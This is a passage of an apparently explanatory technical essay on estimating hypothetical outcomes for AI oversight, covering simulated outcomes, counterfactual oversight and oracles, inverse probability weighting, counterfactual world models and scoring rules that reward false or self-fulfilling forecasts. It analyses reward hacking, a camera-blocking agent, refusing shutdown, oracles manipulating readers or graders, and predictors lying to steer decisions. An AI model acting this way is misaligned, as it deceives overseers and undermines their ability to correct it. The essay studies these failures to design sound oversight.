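Liang and colleagues claim that the simulation can safely come from the AI system's own world model. The model may contain errors, they argue, but these errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. The score of 0.12 in the table supports this claim because it is far above −0.71 and not much below the result with a larger simulator.

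This is a fairly easy test, however, because the simulated outcomes were mostly simple facts, such as whether a product met a requirement. The researchers also collected their comparisons before fine-tuning, so the assistant in training could not influence the simulator. If a system kept using its latest version as the simulator, every change to the assistant would also change the simulator.

The agent can also exploit an error without having caused it. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand's televisions all have 8K resolution, an assistant that steers customers to that brand will get good ratings in hindsight, and training will reinforce the advice. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt doesn't prevent this.

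Farquhar and colleagues found a similar failure in their loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen model (one that training could not change) instead of asking an overseer to judge it, let that model decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it, so the reward hacking returned. The simulated customers in RLHS also respond to what the assistant writes, so the assistant could influence a simulated outcome in the same way.

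Farquhar and colleagues conclude that for future superhuman systems it would be safer to use forecasts and deal with single-step deception by other means. That seems right when an agent can make the outcome look better than it is. For product advice, simulated outcomes seem better, because a customer can easily recognise a bad purchase after making it but can't foresee it.

### Asking people about invented behaviour

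An older method also showed people events that had not happened, but used their answers to learn a general reward function. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first trained a model of the environment on random behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, used this model to invent sequences of behaviour, asked a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trained several neural networks to predict the labels. It invented four kinds of behaviour:

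- behaviour on which the networks disagreed most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose reward the agent would not deserve
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the user had already labelled.

For each kind, ReQueST looked for the sequence τ that maximised

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the sequence fits the kind, p is its probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts.

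In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions without the agent visiting them, and the trained agent never entered the trap. When the researchers instead asked only about behaviour from the training environment, the trained agents fell into the trap 75% of the time. The researchers had designed the task so that ordinary behaviour would rarely reach the trap, which favours a method that lets them ask about any position.

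The best amount of realism depended on the task. Unrealistic sequences were essential for navigation, but in a car-racing game the method did best when the environment model could have produced the whole sequence. Reddy and colleagues point out that people can find unrealistic sequences hard to interpret. Their experiments couldn't measure how this might affect people's labels, because the "users" were programs that applied the true reward function.

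### The agent's own critic

The agent's critic takes the least extra work to obtain, because ordinary actor-critic training already produces one. It may also have the most information to predict from, because in Hudson's proposal the actor and critic are two outputs of one neural network and can use the same information and processing. Hudson argues that it is therefore reasonable to interpret the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs.

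If this is right, the principal does not have to rely on an overseer who understands less than the agent. A critic that had learned the value of Move 37 could rate it highly even if no human understood why it was good. A shared network also avoids the hockey coach's problem of not seeing what the player was responding to.

Hudson's goal has a similar form to MONA's with ideal approval, since both immediately reward an action with an estimate of its action-value. MONA's estimate comes from an overseer who must not use observed outcomes, while Hudson's comes from a critic that learns from them. In Camera Dropbox, a critic trained on received reward would learn that blocking the camera leads to a reward of 1.80 and the intended route to 0.95, and an agent trained on its predictions would block the camera. Hudson's transformation removes the incentive to resist updates but otherwise keeps the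 behaviour that the original goal rewards, including any reward hacking. The principal would have to notice the hack and send an update to stop it.

The shared-information argument also does not establish that the critic is honest. The actor and critic can use the same information, but they are trained differently and need not use it in the same way. Suppose the shared part of the network detects that a supervisor has left the room, and the actor behaves differently as a result. Training encourages the critic to use that fact only if doing so improves its predictions in the situations it trains on. If the supervisor's absence has never affected reward in those situations, the critic's prediction can leave out something the actor responds to.

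Such errors are harder to correct in predictions of hypothetical reward, because the hypothetical situation may never occur. A language model's written answer about its expected reward would be a separate output, which could differ from both the critic's estimate and whatever drives the model's actions.

Finally, a critic that has learned to predict accurately may gain from influencing which action the agent chooses. Hudson notes that it could steer the agent towards an action whose reward is easy to predict. The critic could do this better if it knew everything the actor knows.

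## Getting evidence about actions that are rarely taken

A predictor's errors about rarely taken actions can go unnoticed. The basic remedy is to take these actions occasionally, at random, and grade the predictor when this happens.

Randomness matters because it removes hidden common causes. If a coin had decided when the hockey player shot, the coach's records would have shown the correct success rate for ordered shots, a quarter instead of half. A random draw also keeps the predictor from knowing which predictions will count, so it has reason to take care over all of them. (Random choices can help with honesty too, when the predictions guide the principal's decision.)

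### Consulting a person about a few decisions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to human oversight. He sets out the scheme in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* (Arbital is a website of explanatory essays):

1. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, a person studies the situation and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has acted.
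3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

If a system makes a million decisions a day and consults people about one in 100,000, chosen at random, they review about ten a day and can spend hours on each. Random selection also makes "What would a person have said?" an ordinary conditional prediction, as long as the predictor cannot tell which decisions will be selected.

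According to Christiano, a predictor that understands people well might need very few consultations. For example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker predictor needs regular consultations, although many similar systems can share the data. People also need to be consulted sometimes to stay in practice.

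The usual alternative is to collect labelled examples, train the system once and then deploy it. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that the examples become less relevant as the world changes, and that they may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in real use. Random consultation deals with both problems because any decision can become a training example, and the random selection happens after the system has decided. The graded decisions are then a fair sample of all decisions, so a system that does well on them should do equally well on the rest. Christiano thinks this is more than most present systems need, but he values it as a sign that supervised learning could remain workable for much more capable systems.

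However, a fair sample gives little evidence about very rare mistakes. Suppose the system makes a terrible decision once in a million decisions, or once a day in this example. The coin would select one of these for review about once every 270 years, too late to prevent the damage. The summary of Christiano's grant, in Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists two problems to solve, which are wrong predictions about the human operator and enabling people to oversee matters too complex for them to reason about unaided.

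### Grading answers that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. It can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which receives reward only when nobody sees its answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o the oracle's output. With a small probability, an *erasure* event E occurs. Nobody then reads o, and an automated system waits for the true value of F and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. If E does not occur, the oracle gets zero and its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. The expected reward is therefore

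P(E) × (average of S(F, o) when E occurs).

The oracle's answer doesn't affect the chance of an erasure, and it doesn't affect F after an erasure, because nobody has read it. Proper scoring rules therefore work again, and the oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting the expected value of F given E. A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, and then the oracle gets no reward.

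Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. When nobody read the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody read the prediction. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the predictions people read, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read them.

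Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if investors didn't read the oracle's answer. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and when investors read this, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle graded on answers that people read would settle on 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That answer would be perfectly accurate, but mostly because investors reading it raised the profit.

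The design only works if the principal follows through after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The principal also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer. The same problem arises if several people use oracles with separate random draws, since an erasure hides only one of the answers.

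### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that Christiano's scheme and the counterfactual oracle are the same training method. Each keeps training the system on randomly selected episodes while it is in use, so most of the objections apply to both.

One objection is that learning may be too slow. If each episode has a 0.1% chance of erasure and the oracle needs 1,000 graded episodes to become accurate, people will first see about a million answers, many of them poor. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that the zero reward for ungraded answers could mislead the oracle. Zero is the best possible result under the score −(F − o)², so every ungraded answer looks perfect. Every answer is equally likely to get a zero, so the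 zeros don't change which answer is best on average, but they can obscure the few informative scores.

Other participants reply that the trainer can skip the learning step in ungraded episodes. The trainer can also grade many questions before anyone relies on the oracle, and afterwards use erasures to keep it up to date. These replies seem adequate for common kinds of questions, but they don't help with kinds too rare to appear among the graded episodes.

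The oracle might also have goals that extend beyond the current episode. If one of them is for later copies of itself to score well, a manipulative answer that people read today could serve that goal. Dai argues that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, should discourage this, because sacrificing accuracy now to benefit later episodes raises the current error. Evan Hubinger replies that training may still produce such an oracle if a goal that ignores the boundaries between episodes is simpler to learn. He adds that selecting systems for their performance over many episodes would directly encourage such goals. The choice of training method can therefore remove the reward for long-term scheming, but it doesn't guarantee that the oracle has no long-term goals.

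The automated grader must also be secure, because a capable oracle might interfere with the grader or the outcome. Dai at first thought that simply comparing the answer with the outcome would be enough, but accepted this risk after an objection from the researcher Alex Turner.

Finally, the oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody read them, and the world in which people do read them may be very different. One reply is that the difference will often be small, because the oracle does not search for answers that make themselves true. Another is to ask for predictions that are useful even if the difference is large. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions had the oracle predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Dai's entries was to predict the best future posts on a research forum, since a good argument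 is still good even if reading it changes what people go on to write.

For predictions of reward, the principal can ask about each action separately and promise to pick an action at random after an erasure. *Contest*, Armstrong's post inviting those suggestions, applies this to a million research projects competing for money. After an erasure, the funder picks two teams at random, funds both for a year and compares them. Each project then has only a two-in-a-million chance of being tried per erasure, so the oracle would have to generalise from other projects.

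### Weighting the rare outcomes

The principal often already has a record of past actions, some of which the agent took much more often than others. *Inverse probability weighting* uses such a record to estimate what would have happened if the agent had always taken a particular action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

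Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to patients at random, but less often to the severely ill. Recovery counts as a reward of 1.

| Patients | Number | Chance of getting the drug | Got the drug | Recovered on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 20 |
| Mildly ill | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 450 |

Of the 550 patients who got the drug, 470 recovered, or 85%. This is far too optimistic as an estimate for all 2,000 patients, because most of those who got the drug were only mildly ill. Weighting corrects for this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the action that led to it. A severely ill patient who got the drug counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, and a mildly ill one counts 1/0.5 = 2 times. The estimate is

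(20 × 20 + 2 × 450) / 2,000 = 1,300 / 2,000 = 65%.

This matches the average of the two groups' recovery rates, 40% and 90%.

The method works in general because a patient who would have outcome r on the drug, and who receives it with probability p, contributes r/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average contribution is therefore p × r/p = r, with no need for a model of the disease. To evaluate a new policy instead of a single action, the principal weights each outcome by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses such weights to evaluate one language model from human feedback on another model's responses.

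The disadvantage is noise. Consider only the severely ill patients, and suppose that exactly 40% of such patients recover on the drug in the long run. Each patient contributes 20 with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and 0 otherwise. The variance of one contribution is

20² × 0.02 − 0.4² = 7.84.

With 1,000 patients, the weighted estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(7.84 / 1,000), or 8.9 percentage points. If all 1,000 had received the drug, the variance would have been 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the standard error 1.5 points. One extra recovery among the 50 treated patients moves the weighted estimate by 2 points.

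The problem gets much worse when a hypothetical covers several steps, because the weights multiply. If an agent has a 5% chance of following the hypothetical policy at each of three steps, an episode in which it follows the policy at all three has a weight of 20³ = 8,000. It is better to choose randomly at the start of each episode, with a 5% chance that the agent follows the hypothetical policy throughout. Each episode in which it does so then has a weight of only 20.

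### Correcting a model's predictions

Another option is to train a model to predict the outcome and rely on its predictions. This gives steadier estimates, but if the model is poor, they will be wrong no matter how much data is recorded. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) describes the same trade-off between a noisy method and a possibly biased one.

The *doubly robust* estimator combines them. It starts from the model's prediction for every patient and then uses weighting to correct the model's errors on the patients who got the drug. For a single action, the formula in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) becomes

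estimate = average of [ r̂ + (1/p) × (r − r̂) ],

where r̂ is the model's prediction, r is the actual outcome, and the second term is zero for patients who did not get the drug.

Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of recovery for every severely ill patient. Among the 50 who got the drug, each of the 20 who recovered did 0.5 better than predicted, and each of the 30 who did not recover did 0.5 worse. The errors add up to 10 − 15 = −5. Multiplying this sum by the weight of 20 and dividing by 1,000 patients gives a correction of −0.1, so the estimate is 50% − 10% = 40%.

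The table shows how the methods compare for the severely ill patients if the hospital could repeat the whole exercise many times.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 50% for everyone | 50% | 0 points |
| Weighting alone | 40% | 8.9 points |
| Doubly robust, 50% for everyone | 40% | 7.1 points |
| Doubly robust, correctly predicts 70% for half the patients and 10% for the other half | 40% | 5.6 points |
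| Drug given to all 1,000 | 40% | 1.5 points |

A crude model reduces the standard error only a little, and a bad one can increase it. A model that predicts 90% for everyone leaves the average estimate at 40% but raises the standard error to 9.8 points. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), which extends the method to ranked lists, notes that the method reduces to plain weighting when the model always predicts zero.

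The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. Suppose the hospital wrongly believes it gave the drug to 10% of severely ill patients, so it uses a weight of 10. Weighting alone now gives 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 20%. A model that predicts 40% for everyone has errors that sum to 20 × 0.6 − 30 × 0.4 = 0 on the treated patients, so the doubly robust estimate stays at 40%. If the model is also wrong and predicts 50%, the doubly robust estimate is 45%, which is closer to 40% than the estimate from either the model or the weighting alone.

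An AI developer usually knows the probability of each action, because the agent's policy computes it when choosing what to do. The critic can then serve as the model, and a small number of random trials can correct it. This estimates the average reward under the hypothetical well, but the correction for any single situation is still very noisy.

### Altering an episode instead of imagining a new one

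A record of an episode can also show the chance events the agent encountered, such as which obstacles appeared. An ordinary world model doesn't use this information. To predict what would have happened if the agent had jumped instead of standing still, it generates a new future with new obstacles. A *counterfactual world model* starts from the observed episode and changes only what the other action would have changed.

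Kim and colleagues built counterfactual world models for REINFORCE Look Back, their method of removing luck from an action's return. One of their tests shows the advantage over an ordinary world model. Several agents each try to match a number, and all receive the same reward, which is minus the sum of their squared errors. Suppose one agent misses by 2 and the others' squared errors add up to 50, for a reward of −54. A counterfactual world model holds the others' errors fixed and predicts −50 for the correct action, so the mistake lowered the reward by exactly 4. An ordinary world model has to predict what the other agents will do, and may predict a reward of −30 or −70.

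Counterfactual models were found to be easier to learn in this setting, even with many agents. They also require fewer trials. With ten agents and three alternatives each, making every comparison in the real environment would take 31 interactions per training update, while using the learned models takes one.

Those models learned from pairs of outcomes under the same random events, which only a simulator can provide. Kim and colleagues instead used ordinary recordings of Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds. They trained an image-generating model to predict the next frame. To predict what would have happened under a different action, they worked backwards from the observed frame to the random noise that would have made the model generate it, then ran the model with the same noise and the different action.

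The table compares REINFORCE Look Back with a similar method that samples new randomness for each alternative. Each row is an average over 15 training runs, and the figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Source of the alternatives | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh luck, true simulator | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Same luck, true simulator | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
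| Fresh luck, learned model | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Same luck, learned model | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

A spread of 14 around an average of 7 suggests that a few of the fresh-luck runs failed badly while the others did fairly well. The main benefit may therefore be more reliable training rather than better results from the best runs.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a simpler method that needs no noise inversion. It works with JEPA models (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which predict a compact description of the next image instead of its pixels. The prediction for another action is

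observed outcome + (model's prediction for the other action − model's prediction for the action taken).

Say a model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres at low throttle and 18 at high throttle. At low throttle the boat actually moves 7 metres, because of a hidden current. The method predicts 7 + (18 − 10) = 15 metres for high throttle in the same current.

In four simulated environments, including a robot hand and a ball on a string, this let the models explain 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%. The researchers also used the method to look for an action that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. It found one in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the event's outcome.

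The method assumes that the action and the disturbance have separate effects that add up. A worn motor that delivers only a fraction of the commanded power breaks this assumption. When the researchers simulated this fault in the robot hand, the corrected predictions were worse than always guessing the average, while the uncorrected model still explained 41–42% of the variation.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In the study's example, action A produces a random number U between 0 and 1, and action B produces either the same U or 1 − U. No amount of recorded data can distinguish these two possibilities, because B's results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases. But if A has just produced 0.9, B would have produced 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

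This matters less for training a policy than for judging a single event. Kim and colleagues prove that their training signal is correct on average under any causal model that fits the environment's behaviour, even a wrong one. In the example, B's average is 0.5 either way.

### Actions that nobody should try

All these methods require the agent to have taken the action, or a very similar one, at least occasionally. If the probability of an action is zero, its weight of 1/p is undefined, and the doubly robust estimate is just the model's uncorrected prediction. Counterfactual world models have the same limitation. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of an autopilot that never turns hard, so its records provide no support for predicting a hard turn.

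Making the action extremely rare doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital gives the drug to 0.5% of its 1,000 severely ill patients instead of 5%, only about five get it, and the standard error of the weighted estimate rises from 8.9 points to 28. To get back to 8.9 points, the hospital needs 10,000 patients, of whom about 50 will get the drug. A lower probability spreads the risk over more cases, but reaching the same accuracy still requires taking the action about as many times.

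Even one trial of an action that could cause a disaster may be too dangerous. The principal can try the action in a simulator, or ask people to judge invented examples as ReQueST does, but neither shows what would really happen. Refusing a shutdown request outside a test environment can be this dangerous, and an agent that learns to accept updates will stop producing examples of refusal.

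## Why rewarding accuracy can produce false predictions

When a principal uses predictions to choose an action, only the chosen action has an outcome, so only the prediction about that action can be scored. A predictor can therefore improve its score by giving a false prediction about one action to make the principal choose another. This can happen even if the scoring rule is proper and the predictor has no stake in the decision beyond its score.

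### Steering the choice

Hudson explains the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). A good outcome has a true probability of 50% under action 1 and 25% under action 2. The principal takes the action with the higher reported probability. The predictor then receives the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This rule is strictly proper, and scores closer to zero are better.

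| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | 1 | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | 2 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = **−0.562** |

The predictor is not penalized for the lie, because the principal never takes action 1 and so never finds out. Any report below 25% for action 1 would work just as well. The principal ends up with half the chance of a good outcome that an honest report would have given it, while the predictor's record looks flawless because its report about action 2 was true. Boeken and colleagues get the same result with the Brier score, where the expected penalty is 0.25 for honesty and about 0.19 for the lie.

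This problem differs from ordinary bias, in which an expert cares about the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies such experts. In one example, a mayor will hire a banquet hall for a ceremony if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Exaggerating the chance of rain lowers the forecaster's score, because everyone can see whether it rained no matter where the mayor holds the ceremony. Othman and Sandholm's predictor has no stake in the decision beyond its score, and its false prediction is never tested.

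### What scoring rules cannot guarantee

Othman and Sandholm prove that switching to another rule of the same general kind doesn't help. Their theorem is about a single predictor and the *max decision rule*, under which the principal always takes the action with the most attractive prediction. It says that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure all of the following:

- Every best-scoring report leads the principal to take the action that is truly best.
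- Every best-scoring report is true for that action.
- The predictor loses nothing by being honest about the other actions too.

*Symmetric* means that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score, so the rule treats good and bad outcomes alike. Hudson's formal definition also covers relabelling the actions and the predictors. Symmetry is attractive because the principal doesn't have to specify how good each outcome is.

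With two outcomes, the theorem holds because the expected score of an honest forecast under any strictly proper rule is lowest at one probability and rises on either side of it. For any symmetric rule, that probability is 50%. An honest forecast therefore has a lower expected score for an action with a 50% chance of success than for one with a 25% chance. The predictor does better if the principal takes the second action, even though the principal prefers the first.

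An asymmetric rule can avoid this conflict by giving higher rewards for better outcomes. But Boeken and colleagues show that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no rule can make honesty about the other actions strictly better than lying about them, only equally good.

In the example, the report about the chosen action was at least true. Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that a principal can't always count on this either. Suppose a funder will back an ambitious project if its forecast chance of success is at least 20%, and will otherwise back a conventional one. The true chances are 10% and 50%. If the predictor is honest, the funder backs the conventional project, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the predictor reports 20% for the ambitious project, the funder backs that one, and the expected penalty is

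(0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.10.

The predictor does better by giving a false forecast about the very project that goes ahead.

To state the theorem, let S(F, P) be the expected score for reporting F when the truth is P, with higher scores better. Suppose there are two possible truths, P₀ and P₁, and a false forecast F of P₁, such that

S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁).

The theorem applies to any scoring rule that gives a slightly wrong forecast of something easy to predict a better score than a perfect forecast of something hard to predict. Such a rule cannot guarantee true forecasts, even for the actions the principal takes, if it has to work for every way the forecasts might influence the choice. The Brier score meets this condition. In the funder's case, a perfect forecast of the hard outcome scores −0.25, while a slightly wrong forecast of the easy one scores −0.10 and a perfect forecast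 of it scores −0.09.

This theorem goes beyond Othman and Sandholm's result because it doesn't assume that the principal takes the action that looks best. It also holds when the principal gives every action a nonzero probability. If the funder followed the 20% rule only 99% of the time and did the opposite otherwise, the false forecast would still have a much better expected score. Randomising therefore doesn't remove the incentive to forecast falsely unless the principal also adjusts the scores for how likely each action was. The theorem holds even when conditioning on the action guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

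### Why predictable actions win

A proper scoring rule compares reports about the same uncertain event. When the predictor can influence which event occurs, its expected score also depends on how uncertain that event is. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of success. This is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a 10% or 90% chance, and zero for certain success or certain failure. A predictor that can influence the choice therefore scores as well with certain failure as with certain success, and better with either than with a promising but uncertain option.

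The same is true of predicted return. Under squared error, the expected penalty for an honest prediction equals the variance of the return. On the direct path, the gridworld agent that complies with shutdown requests and has no button to press gets a return of either 24.8 or 0, so the honest prediction of 2.5 has an expected squared error of about 55. Standing still gives a return of 0, which the predictor can forecast without error. The predictor can therefore minimize its expected error by reporting a negative return for the direct path, because an agent trained on its predictions would then learn to stand still.

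Hudson warns that a model trained on such predictions would learn to generate actions that are easy to predict instead of actions the developers want. He gives the extreme example that dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

Hudson also shows how the distortion can grow during training. Small neural networks predicted the outcomes of eight actions, and a simulated principal tended to choose actions with better predictions. Hudson deliberately had the training adjust the networks for their effect on the principal's choice as well as for accuracy. Their accuracy on the chosen actions kept improving, but their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. Around that point, the principal's results stopped improving.

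Hudson's explanation is that the errors reinforce themselves. The less accurate the prediction for an action, the more the network gains by keeping the principal from choosing that action, and correcting the prediction might lead the principal to choose it. A principal who checked predictions only against outcomes that occurred would have concluded that the predictor was improving.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

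A predictor that makes only one forecast can also gain from a false report if the report influences the outcome. Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after the predictor reports p. A report is self-consistent, or a *fixed point*, if f(p) = p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) find in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring report is generally not self-consistent.

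Suppose a newspaper forecasts a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and a higher forecast frightens more depositors, so that the actual probability of a run is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, because f(0.6) = 0.6.

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.234 |
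| 80% | 68% | **0.232** |
| 90% | 72% | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

The best-scoring report is 80%, although the forecaster knows that the true chance of a run will then be 68%. For example, reporting 61% instead of 60% raises the true chance to 60.4%. The inaccuracy adds only (0.61 − 0.604)², or about 0.00004, to the expected penalty, but a run is now slightly more certain, which lowers the penalty by about 0.0008. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, so for a small enough exaggeration it is smaller than the reduction from greater certainty.

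*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already found that proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can do so, even when the true probability always moves by less than the forecast does. They also show that the problem is typical. If the way forecasts affect outcomes is chosen at random, then under fairly mild assumptions the probability that a report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring is zero.

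The error does have a limit. Let L be the most that the true probability can move for each point the forecast moves. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, one of their bounds says that the best-scoring report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|.

In the bank example L is 0.4, so for a report of 80% the limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap between 80% and 68%. The error cannot exceed L/2, so a forecaster with an L of 0.05 would misreport by at most 2.5 percentage points. A principal who knows that the forecasts have little influence can therefore expect these errors to be small. The bound doesn't cover the choice between actions, where a small change in a report can completely change what the principal does.

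Self-consistent forecasts can also be harmful. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be true. The Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since both have an expected penalty of 0.09. The best report of all is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and brings an expected penalty of only 0.054.

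Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a model whose prediction of a stock market fall causes a sell-off. They point out that people may bring about an outcome they can see is bad if acting on the forecast is rational for each individual, as is usual in a bank run.

### Whether training would teach this

All this assumes that the predictor accounts for its own influence when maximising its score. Ordinary training doesn't directly encourage this. Once the outcome is known, the training procedure computes how a slightly different report would have scored against the same outcome and adjusts the model accordingly, without passing any gradient through the report's effect on the world. In the first bank example, when a model reports 80%, runs happen 68% of the time, so training lowers its report until it reaches 60%.

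Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, set out the sceptical view this suggests. A model trained on historical data may learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without ever learning to steer outcomes, because steering has no benefit on data it cannot influence. Hudson nevertheless lists four ways in which a model could come to do it:

1. **Search inside the model.** The model may consider several possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score.
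2. **Selection between models.** A developer who keeps whichever predictor has the better record would prefer the one averaging −0.562 to the honest one averaging −0.693, even if it was steering by accident.
3. **Generalisation.** A model may learn from historical data to aim for good scores, and go on doing so when it knows that its predictions affect what happens.
4. **Other training methods.** Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

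Some existing methods lack the protection of ordinary training. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, which reinforce whatever output earned a high reward, lead to the best-scoring report instead of the self-consistent one, as does learning a Q-value for each possible prediction. A critic trained on squared error has the protection, but a language model that writes its forecast as text and receives the score as a reinforcement learning reward lacks it if its forecasts affect outcomes during training. Training only on questions about the past would restore the protection, though the model might then generalise badly.

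Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested small learners for this behaviour. In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict at the next step. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this. Many did under *population-based training*, which trains several models in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This result supports Hudson's second route.

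In another test, cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. The agents had a discount factor of zero, meaning only immediate reward counted, so they should never have cooperated. A simple policy-gradient agent passed, but Q-learning agents cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection between models. Because these agents usually repeated their previous action, they tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and Q-learning attributed the benefit of the earlier action to the current one. Training an agent only on immediate reward therefore doesn't always stop it from acting in ways that increase later reward.

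Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what its users liked. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further than with ordinary training. This extra change appeared only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that tests on weak predictors may miss the problem in stronger ones. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can favour recommenders that change users' interests, but not how often this happens in real services.

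## Scoring rules that keep predictions honest

In Othman and Sandholm's example, action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25% chance. A predictor gets the principal to switch from action 1 to action 2 by falsely reporting 20% for action 1. Researchers have found four ways to remove the incentive for this lie. Each requires something of the principal, such as sometimes taking a bad action or assigning a number to how good each outcome is.

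### Taking every action sometimes

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the principal give every action some chance and divide the score by that chance. Let d(a) be the probability that the principal takes action a, and s(a) the ordinary expected score of the prediction about it. The predictor's expected score is then

Σₐ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σₐ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor's expected total score is the same as if the principal had taken every action and scored every prediction. The predictor therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice of action. This is inverse probability weighting applied to a score instead of an estimate.

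Suppose the principal takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time.

| Report for action 1 | Expected ordinary log score | Expected score after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | −0.680 | **−1.255** |
| 20% (false) | **−0.598** | −1.479 |

The lie still gets the better ordinary score, but once the principal divides the scores, it costs the predictor about 0.22.

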